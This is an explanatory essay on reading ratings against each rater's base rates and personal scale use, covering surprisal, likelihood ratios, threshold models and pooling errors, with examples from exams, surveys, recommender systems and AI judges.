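# Calibrating feedback by each rater's base rates and personal vocabulary

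## What does it mean to read a rating against the rater's own habits?

Calibrating feedback by rater means interpreting each rating in light of how the person or AI model behind it usually rates. For example, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, label items "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". Ana calls 2 items in 100 "excellent", while Ben calls 40 in 100 "excellent". Each then rates a new item "excellent". Someone who knows their habits will probably give Ana's rating more weight because she uses the word so rarely, whereas someone who only counts labels will treat the two ratings as equal. Information theory measures this rarity as surprisal. Whether Ana's "excellent" deserves the extra weight depends on why she rarely uses the word, which her past labels alone can't establish.

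The problem comes up in exams, the peer review of scientific papers, recommender systems and surveys. In surveys, researchers still ask whether "6 out of 10" means the same thing to different people, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among the main doubts about such scales. The problem also arises in AI training. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) describes annotators who compress, stretch or shift a 0–100 scale, and warns against pooling their ratings as if they all used it the same way. Doing so produces a reward model (a model that learns from human feedback to score another model's outputs) that fits the average rater but no actual rater.

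A rater is any person or AI model that gives feedback on items. A signal is one piece of that feedback, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a word. A rater's base rate for a signal is the share of their feedback that it makes up, so Ana's base rate for "excellent" is 2 per cent and Ben's is 40 per cent.

### From quality to label

Most methods for correcting ratings are based on a simple model. Each item has a latent quality, the unobserved property that the ratings ought to measure. A rater perceives that quality with some error. The rater then compares the perceived quality with a set of thresholds, the levels that separate one category from the next, and reports the category where it falls. Scale use is how a rater turns a judgement into a point on the scale. It is separate from the judgement, so two people can see an item identically and label it differently.

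The idea that perception contains random error goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in the 1850s studied how well people (often just Fechner himself) could tell which of two nearly equal weights was heavier. He attributed disagreements to errors that follow a normal curve around zero (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, in *The History of Educational Measurement*). In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth reports asking 96 people to guess his weight. About half of the guesses fell within five pounds of the average, and the average matched his actual weight of 10 stone 11 pounds.

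No instrument can measure an essay's quality the way a scale measures weight. Edgeworth conceded this in 1888, in a passage that Clauser and colleagues quote: "In intellectual ponderation we have no atomic balance". He settled for taking the mean of many competent judges' marks as the true value of a piece of Latin prose. People usually mean something like this when they speak of an essay's latent quality.

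Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 essays and perceive them in exactly the same way, but have different thresholds for "excellent". Ana uses the word for the best two essays, and Ben uses it for the best 40. They agree completely about the ranking, yet Ben calls 38 essays "excellent" that Ana doesn't. Ben also calls any essay "excellent" that Ana does, but when he calls an essay "excellent", the odds are 19 to 1 that she doesn't.

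In real cases, raters also make errors of perception, so an essay close to a threshold can land on either side of it on different days. *Chance of Pass*, a United Press Association newspaper cable from December 1935, describes an inquiry in which 14 experienced examiners marked 15 school-certificate scripts that had all received the same moderate mark from the examining authority. The examiners gave them more than 40 different marks. When they saw the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdicts of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases. Either their perceptions or their thresholds had changed, and the verdicts alone can't show which.

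On a numerical scale, the two simplest differences between raters are shift (how high their scores sit) and stretch (how widely their scores spread). *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a happiness scale from 0 to 100 on which one person's 70 corresponds to another's 80, which could be purely a difference in shift. *Trust your neighbors* (Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues, 2021), a survey of recommender methods, illustrates stretch with two users who both average 3 out of 5, one by alternating between 1 and 5 and the other by always giving 3, so a 5 would be unusual only from the second user.

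The share of disagreement between raters that comes from shift varies a lot. Edgeworth compared the marks that two examiners gave to the same 400 English compositions. The average mark was 227, and one examiner's marks ran about 20 higher than the other's, a constant gap that he called a "personal equation". Removing this gap lowered the typical discrepancy between the two marks for a composition only from 67 to 64, so most of the examiners' disagreement came from something other than shift.

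Benjamin and colleagues found a more regular pattern with simpler questions. They asked about 3,350 online respondents questions that should have the same answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle is. After allowing for response errors, they could treat each person's answers as a linear transformation of everyone else's, so one number for shift and one for stretch described a respondent's scale use fairly well. A uniform shift alone could not explain the results, because many demographic groups gave much the same average on questions where the overall average was near 70, but their averages differed more on questions where it was near 55.

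Raters who use labels can differ in messier ways, since each label's threshold can vary independently. Ana might use "good" as readily as anyone and be reluctant only to give "excellent". *Rater misbehavior*, a Winsteps help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, suggests first modelling all raters as sharing one understanding of the scale, then giving each rater a personal one, to see who overuses or underuses which categories.

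Personal vocabulary, the broadest of these terms, is the mapping from what a rater thinks of an item to the words or categories the rater uses for it. On an ordered scale, this mapping consists mostly of the rater's thresholds. With free wording, raters can also use the same word for different qualities. Ana may keep "excellent" for originality while Ben uses it for clean prose, and moving a threshold won't turn one usage into the other. Even a numerical scale can hide this sort of difference. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) discusses a user who mistakenly thinks that 1 is a good score and 5 a bad one. That user's base rates might look ordinary, and the mistake shows up only as a negative correlation with other people's ratings of the same items.

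### Why two raters' averages differ

Ben's 40 and Ana's 2 are compatible with quite different stories about the two of them.

Ben may use the scale differently, as with the 100 shared essays, where he sees what Ana sees but has a lower threshold for the top label.

Two raters may also use "excellent" at different rates because they have seen different items. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same threshold for "excellent", and 2 in every 100 ordinary submissions pass it. Ana reads ordinary submissions, so she calls 2 per cent of them "excellent". Ben reads only a shortlist of the best 5 in every 100. Two of those 5 pass, so he calls 40 per cent of what he reads "excellent", even though he is no more generous than Ana.

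Or they may hold different opinions. The magazine gets a great many personal essays, which Ben loves and Ana finds dull. They read the same pile and set the same bar for "excellent", but more of the pile seems that good to Ben. This makes it harder to assume a single latent quality. Either there are two qualities, one for each taste, or somebody has to decide that one reviewer is wrong.

We can't tell which explanation is right from the base rates alone, because all of them produce the same 2 and 40, but they call for quite different treatment of Ben's ratings. If his threshold is low, his "excellent" should count for less than Ana's. If he reads the shortlist, it should count for just as much, and marking it down would penalise essays for having reached him. If his tastes differ, its weight should depend on whom the rating is for, since it is useful to a reader who shares his love of personal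 essays. With real raters, the difference presumably comes from a mix of these causes.

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues describe a shopper who has given the highest rating to every item they bought. A system that compares each rating with the shopper's own average will class this person as easy to please and treat any lower rating as a complaint. But the shopper may be hard to please and careful to buy only what they are sure to like. Benjamin and colleagues raise the same objection to standardizing each respondent's answers against their other answers, a common practice in survey research. Someone who reports high scores on every question about their life may be generous with numbers or may have a good life, and standardizing removes the effect of both. Telling these explanations apart requires information from outside the rater's own record, such as items that several people have rated or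 questions with one true answer for everybody.

Reading a rating against the rater's own habits also assumes that those habits are stable, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Benjamin and colleagues retested people, typically seven weeks later, roughly half of the variance between people in shift had persisted, as had nearly 90 per cent of the variance in stretch. Habits in exam marking look less stable. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) examined severity, a rater's tendency to give lower ratings than other raters would give the same items, in geography and psychology papers in England from 2009 to 2011. Examiners' severity correlated moderately from year to year in geography, but not significantly in psychology. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),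 where the labels people give to train AI may change with their own state while they work. So a record of Ana's labels from last year could be a poor guide to what she means today.

### Two traditions

Educational measurement researchers were the first to study this problem, in the form of examiner severity. Clauser and colleagues credit Edgeworth's 1888 paper on the statistics of examinations with what may be the first discussion of how measurement error affects test scores. The paper divided the error in a mark into parts due to the examiner, the task and the combination of the two. Edgeworth doubted whether a constant gap between examiners should count as error, since it doesn't change the order of the candidates. This is reasonable when the same examiner marks everyone, but *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* points out that when different judges mark different candidates, a difference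 in severity can change the decisions. Early work on test theory seems to have overlooked Edgeworth. Testing researchers now commonly model severity with many-facet Rasch measurement, which places candidates' ability, the difficulty of questions and the severity of examiners on one scale. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, dates this method to a 1989 book by John Michael Linacre and says the field generally considers severity the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. Its size is harder to establish. On the English exam papers, Baird and colleagues found significant differences between examiners with a Rasch model, which fitted the data poorly, and only modest ones with two other methods.

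Researchers working on recommender systems ran into the same problem in the 1990s, and they call the remedy user normalization. GroupLens, which Resnick and colleagues presented in 1994, predicted how much a reader would like an article on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards. It used other readers' 1-to-5 ratings and gave the most weight to readers whose past ratings correlated most closely with that reader's own. From the start, the method allowed for differences in how readers used the scale. If two readers' ratings are perfectly correlated, but one gives only scores from 3 to 5 and the other only scores from 1 to 3, then a 5 from the first leads to a predicted 3 for the second. By 2021, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues treated it as common knowledge that each user has a "personal scale", even when the system defines every point on the scale. They name adjustments for a user's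 average and spread as the most popular corrections.

Testing researchers and recommender designers correct ratings for different purposes. Edgeworth treated examiners' differing marks for a Latin prose as scattered around one true mark, and used statistics to get closer to it. Resnick and colleagues expected readers to disagree because they have different opinions and goals, and built a system that can predict different scores for different readers of the same article. If Ben likes personal essays more than Ana does, a testing researcher will want to remove that difference from the candidates' marks, while a recommender designer will want to keep it for readers who share Ben's taste.

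## How much does a rarely used signal tell you?

The surprisal of a signal measures how unexpected it is. It is the negative logarithm of the signal's probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Ana says "excellent" 2 per cent of the time, so her "excellent" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.02 = 5.64 bits. Ben says it 40 per cent of the time, so his has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.40 = 1.32 bits. A coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, so Ben's "excellent" is slightly more surprising than one head, while Ana's is more surprising than five heads in a row but less surprising than six.

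The logarithm follows from requiring that less likely events have larger surprisals and that the surprisals of independent events add up, as *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains.

This formula uses no information about the item. If Ana called 2 essays in every 100 "excellent" at random, each "excellent" would still have a surprisal of 5.64 bits, but we would learn nothing about the essays. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with a television that shows only static. When the static first appears, the viewer learns that something has broken. After that, every frame has a very high surprisal because nobody can predict the next pattern of dots, but the viewer learns nothing more.

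### From rarity to evidence

To interpret a rater's signal, we need to know how often they give it to different kinds of item. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 essays, of which 100 are good enough to publish. Ana calls 11 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900 "excellent", a total of 20, which matches her base rate of 2 per cent. Ben calls 94 of the publishable essays and 306 of the others "excellent", a total of 400.

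The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the essay is publishable, divided by its probability if the essay isn't. For Ana's "excellent", this is 11 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 11. For Ben's, it is 94 per cent divided by 34 per cent, or about 2.8. If Ana gave out "excellent" by lottery, the ratio would be 1.

The posterior is the probability that an essay is publishable given the signal. Bayes' theorem lets us calculate it by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and converting the result to a probability. The odds that an unread essay is publishable are 1 to 9. Ana's "excellent" raises them to 11 to 9, a probability of 55 per cent, while Ben's raises them to about 2.8 to 9, or 23.5 per cent. Ana's rarer signal is the stronger one here, but only because she so seldom calls an unpublishable essay "excellent".

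Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, propose measuring surprise by how far an observation moves someone's beliefs. They point out that an observation that is very improbable under both of two hypotheses is weak evidence about which is true, even if it looks striking. Their measure is relative entropy, which is the average, over the states the item could be in, of the logarithm of each state's posterior probability divided by its prior probability, weighted by the posterior probabilities. By this measure, Ana's "excellent" provides 0.90 bits about whether the essay is publishable, and Ben's provides 0.11.

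The reduction in our uncertainty can be a badly misleading measure of how much a single signal tells us. Before Ana's "excellent", we thought the essay was probably unpublishable. Afterwards its chances are close to even, so we are less certain, although we have learned a good deal. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* recounts a dispute over this measure in medicine. In 1990 Asch and colleagues considered a test result that raises the probability of disease from 10 to 90 per cent. Uncertainty is the same at both figures, so the reduction is zero, which they took as a flaw in information theory. Measured by relative entropy, the test result provides 2.54 bits of information.

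Surprisal is still useful as an upper limit. A signal can't provide more bits about an item than its own surprisal, because no kind of item can receive the signal more than 100 per cent of the time. Ana's "excellent" could therefore provide up to 5.64 bits about an essay, and Ben's at most 1.32. How far a signal falls below its limit depends on the rater.

A common signal can provide more information than a rarer one. Benish gives the example of a hypothetical medical test with three possible results and four possible states of the patient. The rarest result, which 16.7 per cent of patients get, provides the most information, 0.625 bits. But the most common result, which 43.8 per cent get, provides 0.343 bits, more than the 0.227 bits from the result that 39.6 per cent get.

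### One signal and the average rating

Mutual information is the average of these amounts over all the signals a rater might give, weighted by how often the rater gives each. It measures how much we can expect to learn from a rating before we see it. For Benish's test it is 0.345 bits. In the magazine example, one yes-or-no rating from Ana ("excellent" or not) provides an average of 0.019 bits about whether an essay is publishable, and one from Ben provides 0.106. Ana's "excellent" is much stronger evidence than Ben's, but his ratings provide more than five times as much information on average because 98 of every 100 of hers are not "excellent" and barely change the odds.

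AI judges show the same pattern on real data. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to predict whether users of a Chinese AI assistant had reacted well or badly to its replies, using 1,000 replies of each kind. DeepSeek V3 labelled 116 of the bad replies and 3 of the good ones "bad", or about 6% of all replies. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 615 of the bad replies and 109 of the good ones "bad", or about 36%. The likelihood ratio of a "bad" label is therefore about 39 for DeepSeek V3 and 5.6 for Opus 4.7, though the 39 is rough because it rests on only three false alarms. On average, however, a verdict from DeepSeek V3 carries only 0.05 bits about the user's reaction, compared with 0.22 from Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V3 is thus more useful for identifying a few bad replies with confidence, while Opus 4.7 is better for finding most of them.

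### The threshold case

I made up the hit rates in the magazine example, but if we assume that perception is exact, we can use the threshold model to work out what a signal means from the base rate alone.

Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each rater says "excellent" whenever quality exceeds their own threshold t. The base rate p is then the area under the curve above t. Ana's base rate of 2 per cent puts her threshold at 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and Ben's base rate of 40 per cent puts his at 0.25.

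Write φ(q) for the height of the normal curve at quality q. The expected quality of an item that gets an "excellent" is the average of q over the part of the curve above t:

E(quality | "excellent") = (1/p) × ∫ q φ(q) dq, from t to infinity.

The slope of the normal curve at q is −q φ(q), so the integral is simply φ(t), the height of the curve at the threshold. This leaves

E(quality | "excellent") = φ(t) / p.

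For Ana this is 0.0484 / 0.02, or about 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. For Ben it is 0.386 / 0.40, or about 0.97.

Plant and animal breeders use the same formula to calculate what they gain by keeping only the best part of a population. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* calls the ratio the intensity of selection, k, and gives the variance above the threshold t as 1 + k(t − k). By this formula, the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.33 among essays Ana calls "excellent", and to 0.56 among those Ben does. Her "excellent" therefore indicates a higher expected quality than his, within a narrower range.

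With exact perception, both signals reach their ceilings of 5.64 and 1.32 bits. The average information in a yes-or-no rating is then the average surprisal of its two outcomes, known as entropy. Ana's "not excellent" has a surprisal of only 0.03 bits, so her average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.14 bits. Ben's "not excellent" has a surprisal of 0.74 bits, so his average is 0.40 × 1.32 + 0.60 × 0.74 = 0.97 bits. Ben's average is close to the maximum for a yes-or-no rating, which is 1 bit at a base rate of 50 per cent.

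Under the same model, if a rater reads an essay and doesn't call it "excellent", its expected quality is −φ(t) / (1 − p), which is about −0.05 for Ana and −0.64 for Ben. The expected quality averaged over all essays must stay at 0, so if Ana's rare "excellent" raises the estimate a lot, each of her many other ratings can lower it only slightly. An editor should therefore hardly change their opinion of an essay when Ana doesn't call it "excellent", but should lower it considerably when Ben doesn't. This works only if the editor knows that the rater read the essay and would have used the word above a known threshold. Silence from someone who may not have read the essay is much harder to interpret.

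### When perception is noisy

Raters rarely perceive quality exactly. Let r be the correlation between perceived and actual quality, and measure perceived quality in its own standard deviations. If quality and error both follow normal curves, an essay that a rater perceives as x standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of r times x. Averaging over everything above the threshold gives

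E(quality | "excellent") = r × φ(t) / p.

Breeders also know this result. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the expected gain from selection as the product of the selection intensity, the standard deviation of genetic merit, and the correlation between that merit and the index breeders select on.

Suppose that r is 0.3 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben. An essay that Ana calls "excellent" now has an expected quality of 0.3 × 2.42 = 0.73, and one that Ben calls "excellent" has an expected quality of 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.87. Ana still uses the word a twentieth as often as Ben, but we now learn less from her "excellent" than from his. The standard deviation of the essay's quality is 0.96 after her rating, almost as high as before it, and 0.67 after Ben's. The two signals would raise expected quality equally if Ana's correlation were about 40 per cent of Ben's,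 or 0.36 if his is 0.9.

We can't estimate r from base rates, so we need other evidence. One way to get it is to ask people to rate the same items twice. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, use the mutual information between the two ratings as a lower bound on how much information one rating gives about a person's preferences. On existing data, they got 0.423 bits per rating for a 2-point scale, 0.825 for a 6-point scale and 0.813 for a 10-point scale. The 2-point scale could have carried up to 1 bit and the 10-point scale up to 3.32, so much of the possible information was lost to noise and uneven use of the scale, and the 10-point scale gave no more information than the 6-point scale.

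The bound assumes that preferences stay the same and that the two ratings are otherwise independent. The second assumption fails when people remember their first rating. It also fails when the calculation pools people who use the scale differently, since a generous rater will tend to give high ratings both times regardless of the item. Consistent ratings can also be inaccurate. If Ana always overrates long essays, her ratings may correlate only weakly with quality even if she repeats them perfectly.

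AI judges have similar problems. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts the entropy of a judge's scores into "effective levels", the number of equally used scores that would have the same entropy.

One judge that could give any whole number from 0 to 100 used 37 different scores but had only about nine effective levels. DeepSeek gave one of just four scores (85, 75, 45 or 65) in 70.2 per cent of cases. Nine equally used levels can carry at most 3.2 bits of information, compared with 6.7 for all 101, and they carry that much only if the judge would always give the same item the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each response ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, where a small variation is enough to change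 which response ranks higher.

### Slips of the finger

Even when a rater makes errors of perception, a better essay is more likely to get an "excellent", but a mis-click can land on any essay. Suppose Ana rates 20 essays in 1,000 "excellent", but 15 of these ratings are slips that land on essays of average quality. Even if she perceives quality exactly and gives the 5 deliberate ratings to the best 5 essays, the expected quality of an essay she rates "excellent" falls from 2.42 to about 0.72.

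In the normal model with noisy perception, a higher threshold always makes "excellent" mean more. Slips change this. They don't become less frequent as the rater gets stricter, so they make up a growing share of the "excellent" ratings. The table assumes exact perception and 5 slips in every 1,000 ratings.

| Deliberate "excellent" ratings per 1,000 | Expected quality without slips | Expected quality with 5 slips per 1,000 |
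|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 2.34 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 3.37 | 0.56 |

If raters sometimes use "excellent" by mistake, the word is the strongest signal when a rater uses it deliberately about 25 times in 1,000. It is a weaker signal from a rater who uses it deliberately only once in 1,000 than from one who does so 100 times in 1,000.

In surveys, an error rate that nobody would notice in a common answer can matter a great deal in a rare one. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1 per cent of citizens tick the wrong box. About 19 of the 519 people recorded as non-citizens, or 3.7 per cent, would then be citizens. In the American survey they examined, 105 of the people interviewed in both 2010 and 2012 ticked "non-citizen"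 in 2012, and 20 of them had ticked "citizen" in 2010. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that such mistakes fully account for an earlier finding that some non-citizens vote, but the researchers who reported that finding dispute this.

A click on an AI assistant's dislike button is a much rarer signal than Ana's "excellent". Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16 per cent, so a dislike has a surprisal of about 9.3 bits. They regard explicit clicks as reliable because users gain little by making them. But if users hit the button by accident in 1 session in 1,000, about 40 of the 65 dislikes would be accidents. Before weighting dislikes heavily because they are rare, a developer would want to estimate the accident rate, perhaps by checking how often users immediately undo the click.

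### When rarer does mean stronger

If two raters see comparable items and perceive quality exactly, an "excellent" from the one who uses it less often always indicates higher average quality, however quality is distributed. This is because a higher threshold excludes the weakest items that a lower one would let in, which raises the average of the rest. If their perception is noisy, this still holds as long as they are about equally accurate and give "excellent" by mistake far less often than they give it deliberately.

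The formula requires raters to judge comparable items, which is easy to overlook. Suppose Ben's 40 per cent comes from applying Ana's threshold to a shortlist. If we enter it into the formula as if he read ordinary submissions, we get an expected quality of 0.97. The correct figure is 2.42, the same as for Ana.

Thresholds also have to stay where they were when we measured the base rate. If Ana has become less strict since last year and now says "excellent" as often as Ben, anyone using her old record will take the word to mean 2.42 when it now means 0.97. Paying raters extra for rare answers could alone cause such a change.

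Finally, a rare rating should get extra weight as praise or criticism only if the categories have an order and the rating is at one end of it. Suppose Ana uses "fair" for only the middle 2 per cent of essays, those between the 49th and 51st percentiles. Her "fair" is as rare as her "excellent", and with exact perception it provides the same 5.64 bits, because it places the essay within about 0.03 standard deviations of the average. Testing researchers often measure this kind of precision with Fisher information instead. The expected quality of a "fair" essay is 0, though, so giving the word extra weight as praise or criticism would be a mistake. Words outside any scale are even harder to interpret. If Ana calls 2 essays in 100 "quirky", the rarity of the word doesn't tell us whether she liked them.

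## What errors follow when raw ratings are pooled?

Pooling means combining ratings from several raters as if they all used one scale, usually by taking a plain average. The simplest model of what can go wrong is additive:

rating = item quality + rater shift + noise.

Each rater's shift, which is positive for generous raters and negative for severe ones, stays the same across items. Noise covers everything else and varies from one rating to the next.

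Suppose essay A is better than essay B by 0.5 points, and that shifts and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each essay gets three ratings. If six different people give these ratings, each rating has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 around the essay's quality. An average of three has a variance of 2/3, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/3, or a standard deviation of 1.15. The true gap is 0.43 standard deviations. If shifts and noise are normally distributed, B therefore gets the higher average about 33 per cent of the time.

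If the same three people instead rate both essays, each rater's shift affects A and B equally, so the shifts cancel when we compare the averages. Only the noise remains, with a variance of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.82, and B gets the higher average about 27 per cent of the time. With separate raters, each essay would need six ratings to do as well.

The problem gets worse if A and B are AI systems, and one person rates all of A's outputs while another rates all of B's. With three ratings each, the worse system wins 38 per cent of the time. With a million each, it still wins 36 per cent of the time, because extra ratings reduce the noise but not the gap between the two raters. Evaluators can create a similar setup by accident. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that if nobody controls who rates what,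 most of one system's outputs may go to a lenient rater, which raises that system's score.

### Luck in who rates you

If Ana's shift is −1 and Ben's is +1, two essays that both deserve a 5 will get a 4 from her and a 6 from him.

Medical schools have measured this kind of luck in clinical exams, where students perform a task at each of several stations. Yeates, Moult and colleagues studied one such exam at Keele University (*Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, 2021). All 113 students attempted the same 12 stations, but each student met only one of eight groups of examiners. Most of the examiners also scored a common set of filmed performances, which let the researchers compare the groups. Students of equal ability would average 18.6 marks out of 27 from the harshest group and 20.5 from the most lenient, a gap of 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability.

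The stations differed by much more than the examiners did, with adjusted averages ranging from 16.6 on the hardest to 21.9 on the easiest. But this gave no student an advantage, because they all attempted every station.

### Wide and narrow stretch

The additive model assumes that all raters have the same stretch. When they don't, even shared raters can produce the wrong winner. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third reviewer, Cal, score two essays out of 100:

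| Rater | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 60 | 65 |
| Cal | 62 | 67 |
| Ben | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 67.3 | 60.7 |

Ben prefers A by 30 points, while Ana and Cal each prefer B by 5. Ben's scores usually spread six times as widely as theirs, so all three preferences are equally strong. Pooling the raw scores puts A ahead by a total of 20 points, even though two of the three reviewers prefer B.

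Riley and colleagues describe this problem in machine translation, where professional translators mark errors as major or minor and a formula turns the marks into a penalty. An error that one translator calls minor may be major to another. Harsh raters give larger penalties, so they dominate the average. But Riley and colleagues also consider the possibility that translators who mark more errors are catching real ones that their colleagues miss, in which case their ratings may deserve extra weight.

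Raters can also avoid the ends of a scale, a habit testing researchers call centrality. It hardly affects a middling candidate's marks, but it lowers a strong candidate's and raises a weak candidate's. In *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2021) examined essays from a German language test for university applicants. In their first study, 18 raters marked 307 candidates on a four-category scale, with two raters for each essay. They estimated each candidate's proficiency twice, once correcting for severity alone and once for both severity and centrality.

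The estimates that accounted for centrality and those that ignored it correlated at 0.997, but candidates' ranks still differed by 4 places on average and by as many as 24. A course that admitted the top 20 would wrongly reject three candidates if it used the estimates that ignored centrality. In a second study, with 206 candidates and 12 raters, ranks differed by 3.55 places on average and by at most 15.

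These figures compare two corrected rankings. They measure what centrality adds after correcting for severity, and are little help in judging how far either ranking is from raw averages. They also depend on the assumption that the fuller model's ranking is right. That model fitted the data somewhat better, but nobody knows the candidates' true order. However, the effect could be larger on a longer scale, because four categories leave raters little room to avoid the extremes.

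### False differences and hidden ones

Suppose two towns have equally good libraries, and residents rate only their own town's library. If people in one town habitually give scores 5 points higher, its library will look 5 points better. Surveying 10,000 people instead of 100 won't shrink the gap, but it will make the gap look more certain.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 AI prompts from 0 to 100. More educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in ratings. Still, if liberals had rated half of the prompts and conservatives the other half, pooling the raw ratings would have made the liberals' half look a little safer than it was.

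It's unclear whether these groups saw different amounts of harm or attached different numbers to the same amount. Li and colleagues gave everyone an example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather for 0, and one about trafficking children for 100), but told them to use their own values and judgement for scores in between. Groups can also interpret the question differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

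Pooling raw ratings can also create false changes over time. If a lenient reviewer leaves a team that evaluates an AI agent, the team's average falls and the agent seems to have got worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) therefore warns against reading raw averages across a changing roster, and counts each new version of an AI judge as a new rater. In the evaluation it describes, the scores of the one reviewer who rated every batch showed a trend of 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the 0.102 estimated from all the reviewers after adjustment. Changes in the roster can't explain the trend in her scores, although a change in her own standards could.

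Pooling can hide a real difference in the same way. If Ana, with her shift of −1, marks an essay that deserves a 7, and Ben, with his shift of +1, marks one that deserves a 5, both essays get a 6.

Something similar seems to have happened in a later Keele exam, which had 126 students, two hospital sites and, again, eight groups of examiners. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) found that the groups' raw averages ran from 20.23 to 21.39 out of 27, a range of 1.16 marks. When they estimated what each group would give a student of the same ability, the range grew to 1.85 marks, and a different group turned out to be the harshest. Raw averages would understate the differences between examiners if lenient groups happened to examine weaker students. These estimates are less secure than those from the earlier exam because examiners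 scored the comparison videos on fewer than half of the possible occasions.

### Extra variance

Even when raters' shifts don't favour any particular item, they add variance to the ratings. Suppose quality, shift and noise each have a variance of 1. If a different person rates each item, the ratings have a variance of 3, and only a third reflects quality. If one person rates them all, the variance is 2, and half reflects quality.

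Raters can account for a large share of the variance in ratings. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies in which this share averaged 37 per cent, including both raters' general severity and their reactions to particular people. The average was 49 per cent for judgements that required more inference, such as global ratings of achievement. The share can also be much lower. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* attributes at most 18 per cent of the variance in any one session's results at Paris-Saclay medical school to the conditions of the examination.

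If an analyst treats differences between raters as noise, those differences can hide the differences between the things being rated. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), annotators judged dialogues with systems that recommend products or other items. When the analysis ignored who had given each rating, reliability fell to zero for most of the qualities they judged. Real differences between dialogues appeared once the analysis accounted for some annotators being stricter than others.

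Pooling can also make a result look too certain. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of several AI systems on a benchmark for emotionally expressive text. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. A test that compared the differences between systems with the residual noise found a highly significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But the annotators favoured different systems, and these disagreements were larger than the overall differences between the systems. A test that accounted for this by treating the three annotators as a sample of possible annotators found no evidence that any system was better (p = 0.76).

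Removing each annotator's shift would not have fixed the comparison, because the additive model has no term for a rater who likes one system more than other raters do. With only three annotators, such preferences don't average out.

### Cut-offs crossed or missed

A small shift can change the result for someone near a cut-off. In the German test that Eckes analysed, candidates needed an average of 4.50 to reach the top level in writing. One candidate averaged 4.33 from two severe raters, one of them the most severe of the 29. Another averaged exactly 4.50 from two very lenient raters. After adjustment for severity, the first candidate scored 4.65 and the second 4.03. If the adjustment is right, the raw averages gave the top level to the wrong candidate.

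Adjusting for rater severity would have changed the level of 183 of the 1,359 writing candidates (13.5 per cent), moving 140 of them down. In speaking, it would have changed the level of 231 of the 1,348 candidates (17.1 per cent), moving 208 of them up.

The number of pass or fail results that adjustment changes depends on how many candidates score near the pass mark. In the earlier Keele exam, Yeates and colleagues tried a range of pass marks. At 16.0 out of 27, where nobody failed on the raw scores, adjustment changed one student's result. At 18.7 it changed 18 of the 113 results, or 15.9 per cent. In the later exam, adjustment moved the typical student six places in the ranking and moved 26.9 per cent of students by at least a tenth of the class, but it changed only one pass or fail result. The examiners' severity would therefore have mattered little to a school that only wanted to know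 who had passed, but it would have mattered to one awarding prizes by rank.

A rater's overall severity can also be a poor guide to how strict they are at the pass mark. Suppose Ana and Ben mark the same ten scripts from 1 to 4, and 3 is a pass. Ana gives five 2s and five 3s. Ben gives seven 2s, one 3 and two 4s. Both average 2.5, but Ana passes five candidates and Ben passes three. Ben is stricter about the pass, but he gives the top mark more freely, which brings his average up to Ana's.

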